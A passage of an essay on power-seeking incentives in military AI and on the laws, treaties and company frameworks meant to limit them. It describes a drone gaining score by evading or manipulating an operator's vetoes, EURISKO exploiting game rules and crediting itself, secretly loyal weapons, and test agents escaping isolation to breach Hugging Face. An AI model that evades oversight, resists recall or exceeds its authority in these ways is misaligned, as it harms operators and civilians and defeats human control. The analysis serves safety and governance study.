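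It also leaves a gentler incentive, because the drone can still score more by getting the operator to refuse less often. If leaving doubtful details out of its reports cut the veto rate from 30% to 15%, its average score would rise from 7 to 8.5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that this incentive applies to almost any goal that an agent regards as settled, provided the agent sees no value in the veto as a way to correct mistakes and its goal doesn't depend on the veto-holder's welfare. The agent may remove the person, obey, make itself indispensable or influence the decision, depending on which option sets its goal back least. A goal that includes human welfare rules out removing the person, but it doesn't rule out influencing the decision, which may harm nobody.

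### Paying a system to obey

A designer could reward the drone for each veto it obeys instead of penalising disobedience. If the reward is *c* and the share of vetoed targets is *v*, the drone earns an average of 10(1 − *v*) + *cv* per target by obeying and 10 by evading every veto. The difference is *v*(10 − *c*), which for any veto rate above zero is zero only when *c* is 10.

| Payment for an obeyed veto | Average per target when obeying | Average when evading vetoes | Result |
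|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 | Evading earns 3 more |
| 8 | 9.4 | 10 | Evading earns 0.6 more |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 12 | 10.6 | 10 | A veto earns more than a strike |

If each veto earns 12 points, the drone scores highest by getting its proposals vetoed. It could propose one ambulance after another as a target and earn 12 points each time without firing.

Giving the drone 10 points for each vetoed strike works only if every strike is worth exactly 10 points to it. Suppose a radar station is worth 25. The drone would still lose 15 points if that strike were vetoed, so it would have a reason to evade the veto. Now suppose that each missile it saves is worth 2 points later in the mission. An ordinary strike is then worth only 8, so the drone gains more from a veto than from the strike. The designer could award the exact value of each vetoed target, but somebody has to estimate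 that value during a battle. If the drone supplies the estimate, it can gain more points by exaggerating.

Making a drone indifferent to vetoes also only weakly ensures its obedience. A drone that scores the same with or without vetoes has no reason to destroy the tower, but also none to keep its radio working. It would fly through a valley without reception if that saved a tenth of a point in fuel.

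Obedience in tests also doesn't show that the reward is right. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes that systems can appear cooperative while keeping a latent incentive to resist intervention, if their training rewarded continued operation. A drone in a simulator with no tower and no radio shadows will obey every veto because it has no alternative. All of these repairs also depend on the trained network pursuing the reward the designers wrote, which it may not do.

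A more promising approach is to make the veto useful to the system. Suppose that a strike on a real missile launcher earns 10 but one on a civilian vehicle costs 40, and that a share *q* of the vetoed targets are civilian. Striking a vetoed target is then worth

10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 10 − 50*q*

on average. This is negative when *q* is above 20%, so a drone that expects more than one veto in five to be correct does better by listening. If all the vetoes are correct, ignoring them would reduce its average from 7 to −5, and it has a good reason to protect the operator and the tower. *The Veto Variable* likewise finds that the incentive reverses for an agent that is genuinely uncertain about its objective.

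This depends on the drone continuing to treat the operator's vetoes as new information. If better sensors led it to estimate that only 10% of vetoes were correct, striking a vetoed target would be worth 5 points and the old incentive would return. Operators also veto strikes for reasons unrelated to identification, such as a ceasefire that begins in an hour. The drone could treat such a veto as a correction only if the score included those reasons.

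### EURISKO's fleets

Four decades before Hamilton's talk, a program did find unintended ways to win a simulated war. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 1981, players of the science-fiction war game Traveller met in San Mateo, California, to choose a national champion. Each had designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University entered a fleet developed by his program EURISKO, which searched for useful ideas and rules of thumb.

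EURISKO started with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. It changed the design, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and tried to work out a general rule from the differences between winner and loser. It simulated about 10,000 battles, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). It could not have tested every design, because a single ship with about 50 settings and about 10 values for each has some 10⁵⁰ possible designs.

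The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Its opponents usually had about 20 ships with enormous guns. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and the enemy with 15. After four exchanges the count was 46 to 1, and the fifth destroyed the last enemy ship. Several opponents resigned almost at once.

Other parts of the design exploited the rules more directly, as Lenat recounts in *EURISKO*. A hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a ship with 99 people would drop to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the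 battle could start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

The organisers banned repairs and changed other rules for 1982. EURISKO won again, this time with fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, writes that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one of them, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. Of the examples here that a simulation actually allowed, this is the closest to Hamilton's story, because the goal was to beat the enemy and destroying one's own ship helped. The organisers also had the same difficulty as Hamilton's fictional trainers, who penalised one act and got another. According to Johnson, the organisers said they would end the tournaments if EURISKO won a third time.

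EURISKO won with Lenat's help. He checked its work every morning, removed rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory and EURISKO 40%, although he says the program came up with all the innovative designs. He was happy to exploit loopholes because he wanted to win a tournament, but he thought few of the program's discoveries would apply to real ships, since they depended on quirks in the rules.

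EURISKO also produced an unplanned means inside its own scoring system. It assigned each concept a numerical worth and recorded which rule had created it. Johnson reports that during one run, a new rule's worth kept rising although the rule did nothing useful. The rule searched for the highest-rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. The scoring system made this an easy way for a rule to gain worth, though nobody had decided to reward rules for taking credit.

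### When avoiding friendly fire costs victories

A more recent simulation dealt directly with harm to the system's own side. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained programs to fly fighter aircraft in two-against-two battles. An aircraft earned 1 to 2 points for destroying an enemy. It lost 2 points if an enemy destroyed it, 2 if it destroyed a friendly aircraft, and 5 if it left the map.

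The researchers compared this reward with two alternatives. In one, each aircraft also received half of its partner's reward. In the other, the shooter and the victim of friendly fire each lost 2 points. Across 1,000 test battles per version, the original reward did best and the shared reward did worst. The extra penalty reduced friendly fire but led to noticeably more draws, because the aircraft became more cautious. Selmonaj and colleagues concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance, and they kept the original reward.

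The aircraft gained nothing by shooting a partner, so this is a side effect of pursuing the enemy, not a means like destroying the tower. The reward only deducts points for it. If destroying an enemy earns 1.5 points and destroying a partner loses 2, a shot with a 40% chance of the first and a 20% chance of the second has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 points. A program that maximises its score should take that shot, though a commander might not.

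The engineers' choice matters as much as the program's. They judged the rewards by wins, losses and draws, and counted a win even if one friendly aircraft had shot down another. Anyone who picks the version with the most wins will therefore tend to pick one that tolerates more friendly fire, without deciding how much is acceptable.

Under Selmonaj and colleagues' shared reward, the more agile of the two aircraft types did well, but the less agile type did worse, perhaps because it could collect points for its partner's kills. Their study doesn't show that individual rewards are generally better, since a team reward worked better for Dantas and colleagues.

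Their formula may contain another unplanned incentive. The reward for a kill was supposed to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but in the printed formula it grows as the remaining ammunition shrinks, so a program could earn more by wasting shots before a kill. This may be only a misprint, and the researchers don't report any program doing this.

They also trained a commander, a separate program that told each aircraft whether to attack or escape and which enemy to attack. Its reward left out the friendly-fire penalty. This probably did limited harm, because the programs that did the shooting had already trained with the penalty. But if the commander could also have retrained or replaced those programs, its reward would not have directly encouraged it to preserve what they had learned about avoiding friendly fire.

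### Why most combat programs have little room for this

Selmonaj and colleagues' aircraft could never have behaved like Hamilton's drone. Each could change heading in 13 ways, fly at 9 speeds, and fire a cannon and in some cases rockets. The fighting programs trained on a map 30 kilometres across, in battles of 200 time steps at the first stage and somewhat more later. They received information about positions, speeds, headings and ammunition, but nothing about an operator or a radio link. Every battle began with fresh aircraft in random positions, so the programs couldn't carry an advantage from one battle to the next.

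Their discount factor of 0.95 gave them a horizon of about 20 steps, and Lockheed Martin's flying policies had a similarly short horizon. A short horizon also limits the value of evading vetoes. If the drone in the veto example discounted by 0.95 for each target, the extra 3 points per target would add up to at most 3 / (1 − 0.95), or 60, however long the campaign lasted. A penalty of 100 would therefore be enough to protect the operator, though not the tower.

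Limiting a system to a few kinds of action doesn't stop it from exploiting loopholes in a game's rules, as EURISKO showed. It could only design and test fleets, yet it found plenty to exploit in a few hundred pages of rules. But because it had no way to bribe the organisers or sabotage another player's computer, its plans could only use loopholes inside the game.

### Design choices that remove the limits

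Militaries have good reasons to build systems without these limits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) identifies speed, cost and resistance to jamming as the main reasons for giving weapons more autonomy.

Jamming affects the veto most directly. A drone that needs permission for every strike can't attack when the enemy jams its radio. Letting it continue without permission when it loses contact would fix this, but silence would again count as permission, and losing contact would raise the drone's average from 7 points to 10. The drone would then have an incentive to let itself be jammed, or to fly where its own side can't reach it. A designer could avoid this by having the drone return home when it loses contact, but then the enemy could stop any attack with a jammer.

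Giving a system a longer time horizon and more to control removes other limits, as it would for the combat programs described earlier. Letting it keep fuel or equipment between missions adds to the effect, because anything it gains now can also raise its later scores.

Language models widen the range of possible actions the most, because they can write messages, use software and give instructions to people. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) names four features that make language-model agents attractive to militaries: initiative, interpretation, goal orientation, and memory that changes as they work. It argues that the same features undermine human judgment, and that some of these agents are fundamentally unsuitable for the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

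In the veto example, an agent that interprets its orders could decide that a veto on one launcher doesn't cover the launcher beside it. With memory, it could learn which officers usually refuse and send its requests to the others. With initiative, it could do this before anyone asked it to find a target. None of these steps requires it to attack anyone, and each might look like ordinary staff work.

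Time pressure could reduce the drone's incentive to get around its operator, because a rushed operator may veto fewer targets. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that operators often have only seconds to check a target that a computer suggests. If haste reduced the veto rate from 30% to 2%, obedience would earn the drone 9.8 points per target, and evading vetoes would add only 0.2.

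## Rules on the goals that designers may give to military AI

When a machine seeks control of a valley because its designers chose to reward it for control, a government can forbid that choice, require a licence for it or hold the person who made it responsible. Records of the reward code may show who wrote the line that rewards control and when, but no such line exists if the power-seeking was unplanned.

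But some governments want AI that is designed to seek power, and those same governments would have to write and enforce the rules. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

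Few existing or proposed rules cover the goals that designers may give to military AI. Most cover the use of force, such as which targets a weapon may attack and how much control people keep over the attack. Suppose one machine is designed to hold a valley until its commander recalls it, and another to hold as much ground as it can for as long as it can. Both could destroy the same tanks for a month, and a rule about targets would apply equally to both, but only the second machine has a reason to resist being recalled.

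### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Because the review concerns the weapon's use, the goal that designers give an AI matters only as evidence of what the weapon will do.

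A military AI's reward function can be good evidence of whether it will attack unlawfully. If the function gives points for every person killed in an area, including those who are wounded or surrendering, reviewers have a strong reason to expect unlawful attacks. A reward for holding map squares is harder to object to, because no rule of war forbids holding ground. Reviewers would have to work out what the machine might attack to hold that ground.

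Existing law gives reviewers one ground for objecting to an open-ended goal. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A weapon that gains points by avoiding its operator's vetoes makes that duty harder to carry out. A reviewer could reject the weapon on this ground without deciding whether a machine may value power.

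The procedure has two large weaknesses. First, each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. (The United States never ratified the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.) Second, a review works better for a missile, which stays the same for years, than for a program whose reward an engineer can change in an afternoon. Each order can give a language model a new goal, and reviewers can't examine every order in advance. They would have to approve a range of orders and require separate software to block the rest.

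### The US directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration revised in 2023, requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Some systems are exempt, including certain supervised defences against incoming missiles. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions.

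Another requirement comes close to limiting the goal. The weapon should complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it should stop or get further input from the operator. A machine that tries to keep control for as long as possible has an incentive to continue without asking. But the directive has no rule about reward functions, so officials could approve an open-ended reward if the weapon stopped on time in every test.

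The approvals also make clear who is responsible, because a named official accepted the weapon before it went into service. That would be more useful if the application had to include the reward function and describe what the designers expected it to encourage.

The directive may change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government hadn't published one by late September, according to InternetUA's summary of a Washington Post investigation. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them, since people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

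### Limits on time, area and targets

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. The ICRC proposes these limits to protect people and keep humans in control of force, but they would also remove some of a machine's reasons to seek power.

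| Limit | How it might apply to a machine holding a valley | What the machine would have less reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Its mission ends at dusk | Save fuel and ammunition for next week |
| Area | It may not act beyond the ridge | Seize a depot on the far side |
| Scale | It may make no more than three strikes | Take over another unit's drones |

The drone in the veto example shows how much a short mission can help. If it attacks its operator, it loses 7 points and then gains 3 on each later target. In a three-target mission, only two targets are left after the attack, so the drone would gain 6 points and lose 7. It scores higher by leaving the operator alone, even if nobody has written a penalty for killing him.

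This works only if the drone's score stops growing when the mission ends. If the score continues to grow after dusk, the drone has a reason to get around the deadline. A designer can enforce the deadline from outside, with a timer that the drone can't reach, and also write it into the goal by giving no points for anything after dusk. The second measure protects the first, because a drone with nothing to gain after dusk has no reason to tamper with the timer.

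The ICRC would limit attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become military targets through their use or location. A civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it. Under this limit, a machine ordered to hold a ridge could destroy the tanks climbing it but couldn't blow up a civilian bridge on the route there, even if doing so would make the ridge easier to hold.

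The draft that governments discussed in August 2026 included neither this limit nor the ban on targeting people. The ICRC proposed wording to add both in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It argued that an autonomous weapon aimed at people would almost always risk breaking the law, for instance by attacking soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also warned that police forces and criminals might acquire such weapons.

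### The draft rules in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 30 days in formal meetings on possible elements of an agreement.

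The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This covers a drone that finds and attacks a tank, but it may not cover a program that decides which ridges to capture and sends other units to take them, depending on how closely the program is integrated with the weapons. If the program is excluded, the rules would not apply to the system with the longest time horizon and the most to control, which has stronger reasons to seek power than any single drone.

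The August draft had no rule on goals, but several of its requirements would have made it harder for militaries to ignore them. According to the ICRC's working paper, the draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. Weapons had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and states had to test them in realistic and varied conditions. For example, a military would struggle to explain why a machine had left its assigned position to guard a fuel depot without examining the goals it had been trained to pursue.

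American and Russian diplomats removed some of these requirements in early September. InternetUA reports that they made changes for about 15 hours at the end of the talks, behind closed doors and with about ten lawyers each. They cut the requirements for predictable and reliable operation, ethical considerations, and human review of targets chosen by AI. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports the removal of human review. The American position is odd, since the US directive then in force required similar tests.

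The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. At a meeting the following week, the group's chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Those elements still included human judgement and control, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

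Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing law applied in full and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He accepted that people should control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. On that view, a state could set a weapon's goal once and count that as control over everything the weapon did for the rest of the day.

### What the November conference decided

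The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran past its planned end on the 20th. A majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording became weaker as the week went on:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
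| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

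The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Løvold reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and that its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

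Work will therefore continue, but Russia and the United States can each block a binding result. To get around them, a majority of the CCW's members can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 members ready to negotiate, one more than the 65 needed. Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States never joined either of those treaties, and they would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons made without them.

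### What the United States and China said about human control

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

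The White House put an earlier, narrower promise in writing. After Xi met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, it reported that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's unwritten version covers far more decisions, but a government could later deny it or claim that an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is "involved".

None of these statements restricts the goals that designers may give a military AI. A system that obeys a general exactly is under human control, even if he has told it to win him as much power as possible.

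### The Beijing red line

A statement by scientists comes much closer to a rule against power-seeking. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Tsinghua University computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed on several red lines for AI, one of which was that no system should act to unduly increase its own power and influence. Others concerned self-copying, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception.

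The red line on power covers both designed and unplanned power-seeking, whether or not anyone fires a weapon. For example, a logistics program that quietly reserved half an army's trucks might cross it without breaking any rule about targets.

Anyone applying it to a military system would have to decide what "unduly" means. A commander who orders a machine to take a ridge will say that he asked for the power it gains by doing so. One workable test would compare what the machine controls with what its orders gave it. Under this test, a machine could use the drones assigned to it but could not talk another unit into handing over more. A rise in POWER or empowerment could alert investigators, but they could not tell from either measure whether the machine had permission.

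The red line also applies only to the AI's own power, so a system that increases the power of its brigade or its general might not cross it. Scientists, not governments, signed the statement, so it is not binding.

### What suppliers can refuse

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can set their own conditions. These may matter a lot, because US forces now use commercial models in combat. According to InternetUA's summary of the Washington Post investigation, they used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

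Anthropic refused to let the defence department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

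The department's argument has some force, because an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights. But only a law can bind every supplier. One company's refusal to sell something can delay the government but doesn't stop it from buying elsewhere, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the height of the dispute.

Both of Anthropic's limits concern how its models are used. A contract that rules out fully autonomous weapons would still let a model plan a campaign to win as much territory as possible, as long as people approved each attack. Suppliers have more influence over goals than their contracts suggest, because they train the models. A company could train a model to ask for a stopping point whenever an order has none, or to turn down resources its orders don't cover. The customer might object that the model disobeyed orders, so the contract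 would have to describe this behaviour.

### Power sought for somebody else

A machine that seeks power for its principal can be dangerous even when it obeys perfectly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines the most serious case, the seizure of a country. Anyone who attempts this today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems replace them, a leader no longer needs their consent.

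Davidson and his co-authors identify three sources of danger. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone with access to a system during development could give it a secret loyalty, which it would hide until the right moment. Or a small group could have exclusive use of AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

A secretly loyal weapon is a case of designed power-seeking that most of the people responsible for the weapon don't know about. It might fight normally for years, because serving the army and serving the hidden principal require the same actions until the day of the coup. Rules that require human control don't help much here, because the person leading the coup is a human who controls the weapon.

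The researchers' proposals include rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and spreading control of powerful systems among several people and institutions. They also suggest that governments buy military AI from more than one developer, which makes it less likely that the whole force is compromised but more likely that part of it is. For example, if each developer has an independent 5% chance of supplying secretly loyal systems, a country with one developer has a 5% chance that its whole force is compromised. With three developers, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.7%, but the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14%.

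Whether buying from three developers makes the country safer depends on how much of the force a coup needs. Davidson and his co-authors note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when nobody else intervened. Having three suppliers therefore protects a government only if the loyal systems, or the people commanding them, will resist the others. But permitting machines to fight their own side brings back the risk of a weapon that nobody can recall. It would be safer to let machines refuse unlawful orders and have people decide on any further action.

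A rule on goals could help with the open kind of loyalty by requiring the principal in a machine's goal to be an office, never a named person. The machine would then obey the next general when the present one is dismissed. The goal would also need to state the limits of the office's authority. Otherwise, whoever held the office could use the machine against the government that appointed him.

### Checking a goal that nobody can see

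The most practical objection to all such rules is that they are hard to verify, because a goal may be a few lines of code. A foreign inspector who visits an airfield sees the same drone whichever reward function its makers used to train it. The reward function may not be on board, because a trained policy runs without it. The drone's owners could also install different software soon after the inspector leaves.

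Treaties have banned weapons by purpose before. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the ICRC credits it with stopping them before they came into wide use, even though the protocol has no inspectors. This precedent is encouraging, but it was an easy case because armies had little need for such weapons and blinded soldiers would have been obvious evidence of a violation. Nobody can tell from an AI's conduct in battle whether it values control for its own sake.

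The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison. It prohibits toxic chemicals unless they are for permitted purposes and their types and quantities fit those purposes. A purpose, like an AI's goal, can't be observed directly, so inspectors examine stocks, records and equipment. Inspectors of military AI could similarly ask why a machine meant for one-day missions was trained in month-long campaigns, or why a targeting program has authority to order fuel. Such signs would be more reliable evidence of a long planning horizon and wide control than of the reward itself.

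A government could also let others check its code later without showing it now. It would run each version of the reward function through a standard procedure that produces a short fingerprint, and give the fingerprint to a neutral body. If an accident led to an investigation, the government could hand over the code, and investigators could check whether the fingerprint matched. A match would prove that nobody had altered the file since, but not that the drone had trained on that file or that the network had learned the goal written in it.

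The objection is largely right between rival states, and a treaty should depend on what inspectors can see. The objection is much weaker inside a single state, where a defence ministry can make its suppliers hand over the reward code, the training exercises and every fielded version, and punish those who refuse. Its auditors would still have to look for goals that training produced by accident, but they could read the reward code to find any bonus for keeping control forever.

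### When a rival doesn't comply

A military might also refuse any limit that its enemies could ignore. How strong this argument is depends on what the limit costs. If an open-ended goal raises a country's chance of winning a war by *g*, and winning is worth *W*, the goal gains *gW*. If it also adds a risk *r* that the system will ignore a recall, at a cost of *C*, it loses *rC*. The country does better to accept the limit, whatever its rival does, when

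*rC* > *gW*.

With *g* at 2 percentage points, *W* at 100, *r* at 1% and *C* at 500, the country gains 2 from the open-ended goal and loses 5, so it should give the goal up even without a treaty. If the goal raised the chance of winning by 10 points, the gain would be 10, more than the loss, and the country would give the goal up only if its rival did the same. It would then want a way to check that the rival had done so, which is the hardest thing to provide.

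Rules that keep a weapon obedient to its own side are mostly of the first kind. No army benefits from a drone that won't return when recalled, so enemies need little trust in each other to adopt requirements for a stopping point and dependable recall. A rule requiring human approval for every strike is more often of the second kind, since approval slows the weapon and fails under jamming. Governments that can't agree on rules of the second kind could still adopt the first. However, a leader who expects to give the orders may underestimate *r*, and competition gives him a motive to do so.

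### Supremacy as a lawful aim

The laws of war allow armies to try to win. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, an early treaty on those laws, called weakening the enemy's military forces the only legitimate object of war. Control of the air fits that description. The UN Charter forbids wars of conquest, but that rule applies to a government's decision to use force, not to the goal programmed into a drone. A ban on machines that seek supremacy would outlaw an ordinary military aim, and the states with the strongest armed forces would reject it.

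A rule can regulate how designers specify a system's aim without restricting the aim itself. A commander might order a system to stop enemy aircraft from seriously interfering with a landing between 4 and 9 in the morning, using the 12 drones assigned to it, and to return when called. The aim of this order is air superiority as the U.S. Air Force defines it, and the order specifies whose power the system serves, over what, with which resources and until when. An order to keep as much control of the air as possible has the same lawful aim but leaves all of this open. A licensing official could approve the first order and send back the second without ruling on whether supremacy is a proper aim.

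## Rules for power-seeking that nobody designed

A system may exceed its orders even when they are precise. A system ordered to protect a landing with 12 drones could take over a thirteenth, because an extra drone would make the landing safer and training may have taught the system to put the mission ahead of the limit. A ban on making power a machine's goal wouldn't apply, because nobody gave the system that goal. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the order or the reward code.

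The break-in at Hugging Face shows the same difficulty, because nobody could have been punished under a law against ordering such an attack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the AI agents to target the company. During a cybersecurity test, they got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own.

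Rules for unplanned power-seeking therefore have to depend on what a system can do or has done. They can require tests before release, monitoring during use, a reliable way to stop the system, and someone who is accountable for harm regardless of intent. Testing alone isn't enough. If a system exceeds its authority on one mission in 1,000, a laboratory that runs 300 test missions has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of seeing no failure. About 3,000 test missions without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, but an army that flew 10,000 missions a year at that rate would still have about ten failures. Monitoring could catch some of them if someone can stop the system in time.

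### The EU code on loss of control

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks, including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists power-seeking, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals as possible causes, whether or not anyone intended them.

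Before putting a model on the EU market, a company must compare the model's risks with limits it has set in advance, and it may not go ahead if the risks are unacceptable. Later incidents create further duties. For example, the company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems.

The company does most of the checking. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission's AI Office oversees both. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and ask a company to withdraw it. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still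 applies to it, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its duties.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies the code. It sorts models into three tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Finish well-defined tasks with many steps, and deceive people only in narrow situations when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Match a human expert on long projects, and reliably evade several kinds of test, including checks on its written reasoning |
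| 3 | Outperform the best experts and work alone for long periods, while monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control |

These tiers measure only ability, so a model that could escape but never tries would be in Tier 3, while a clumsy model that tried at every opportunity might stay in Tier 1. It makes sense to track ability, because the inclination to escape could appear later, but a company also needs to know whether its model tends to go beyond what it is allowed to do.

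The tests also become less informative at higher tiers, because a Tier 3 model could hide the abilities that put it in that tier. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating a single measurement of ability as a minimum, and it has sometimes acted as if a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It also describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

In its framework, OpenAI writes that it "may" ask independent experts to evaluate a model or its safeguards, whereas the code makes outside evaluation the default. The framework mostly covers released models, and covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight. This limit matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

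### What the laboratories promise

The leading companies also have their own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these frameworks share several features, including conditions for halting development, a schedule of tests, and some form of internal and external oversight.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards when a model reaches either of two levels of dangerous ability. At the "High" level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before it deploys the model. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

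The weak point is that management wants to release products and can overrule its advisers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model, Astra, could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra needed stronger safeguards because it was at this level.

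An ability threshold works only if somebody notices that a model is close to it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning on all its more capable models. Programs check the network's activations at every token, or piece of text, and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This adds about 20% to the computing cost. In August, OpenAI also paused some training for about two weeks and began rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the tighter safeguards to the break-in and early evidence about Astra.

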